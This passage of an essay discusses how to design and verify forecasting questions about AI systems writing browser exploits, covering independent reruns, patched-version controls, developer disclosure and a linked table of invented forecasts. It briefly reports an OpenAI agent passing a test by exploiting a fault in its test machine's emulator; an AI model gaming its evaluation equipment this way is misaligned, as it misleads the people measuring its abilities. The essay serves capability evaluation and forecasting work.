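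The exploit then runs from the developer's machine against the assessor's computers, on a network with no outside connection. If the random number in the protected file is 64 bits long, the chance of guessing it is about one in 18 billion billion.

The assessor should also try the exploit on a copy of the software with the flaw fixed, where it should fail. This would catch an exploit that succeeded through a fault in the test equipment, like the one an OpenAI agent wrote for the emulator running its test machine. ExploitBench uses this kind of comparison for its easier stages, running the model's code on both the vulnerable and the patched version of V8 (Cheng et al.). For a zero-day, the developer would have to supply the fix, which is feasible, since OpenAI's pipeline wrote a patch for each of its 948 bugs.

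Proving who wrote the exploit is harder. The assessor can search the record for forbidden help, but the developer might leave something out of it. A better check is to run the AI system again, from the permitted starting information, on machines the assessor controls. One failed run wouldn't prove much, but if the system writes a working exploit in one run out of five, ten independent runs give an 89% chance of at least one success.

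Afterwards, the assessor sends the details of the flaw to Google privately and publishes only the facts the question requires. Once users have the fix, Google can check the exploit against its hash and confirm that it used the flaw.

### What the rewritten question would still miss

Developers don't have to take part in the test. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had written a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities and escaped the browser and operating system sandboxes. Anthropic holds the evidence needed to judge its reliability. OpenAI was in the same position in October, when the model behind its Linux results was still unreleased. A developer may also keep quiet to avoid attracting regulators, or because its staff are busy fixing the flaws.

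How the question resolves therefore depends on the developer's willingness to have its AI system tested, as well as on the system's ability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 70% chance that an AI system writes a good enough exploit, and a 50% chance that its developer then arranges an independent test. The question would have a 35% chance of resolving as yes. A "no" would mean only that nobody had demonstrated the ability under these rules, and AI might still have it. Employees of the developer might also know the answer months before other forecasters.

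The limit on human help will also cause arguments. OpenAI says its Linux pipeline has separate "scout agents" and "analyst agents" for finding bugs. If people used their knowledge of kernels to divide the work this way, some of their expertise was built into the tools. A manual on escaping Chrome's sandbox should not be allowed and a general checklist for searching source code probably should, but many real instructions would fall in between, and the assessor would have to judge those.

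A developer can also make thousands of attempts and submit only the best exploit, so a "yes" would show that AI can write one such exploit, but not how often it succeeds or what each success costs. The question covers only one browser on one operating system, so it could resolve as "no" in a year when AI systems repeatedly broke into iPhones.

### A linked set of questions

Several of these problems are easier to handle with a set of questions with the same target and dates, each adding one requirement. The table shows invented forecasts by two people for Chrome. Each row includes all the requirements in the rows above it.

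| By the end of 2027, an AI system has… | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Found and reproduced a new vulnerability | 98% | 98% |
| Used it to execute code in the process that handles web pages | 95% | 50% |
| Escaped the sandbox and read the protected file once | 90% | 42% |
| Succeeded in at least 87 of 100 attempts | 40% | 40% |

If a forecasting site asked only the last question, the two would appear to agree. In fact, A thinks that AI will almost certainly write a complete exploit but may struggle to make it reliable. B doubts that AI will write one at all, but expects any complete exploit to be reliable. Dividing the last forecast by the one above it shows the difference:

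A: 0.40 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 44%

B: 0.40 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 95%

Suppose A and B both learn that an AI system has read the protected file once. This should more than double one forecast and barely change the other, leaving A with a 44% chance that AI will pass the reliability test and B with 95%.

Another pair of questions can separate AI's ability from the evidence for it. One accepts the developer's own announcement, and the other requires an independent test of the same achievement. If a forecaster gives them 65% and 40%, the 25-point difference reflects doubt about outside confirmation rather than about AI's ability. A similar pair, in which one question allows expert help and the other doesn't, would show how much people still contribute.

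A set of linked questions would also have shown changes in 2026 that a single question missed. The bug question resolved in March, so it could not reflect anything that happened later. A strict question about independently confirmed, reliable exploits might have stayed at "no" all year. Questions about the stages in between would have resolved one after another as Anthropic's models went from crude Firefox exploits without a sandbox to one-click code execution in Chrome.

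The real-victim question should be separate from this sequence, because attackers can succeed without meeting the earlier requirements. If exploit_agent broke into even one French website with an exploit it wrote, the question would resolve as yes, even though the website ran outdated software and nobody had measured the exploit's reliability. A forecaster who placed this question at the top of the sequence might wrongly conclude from a yes that criminals could also use AI to break into an up-to-date browser.
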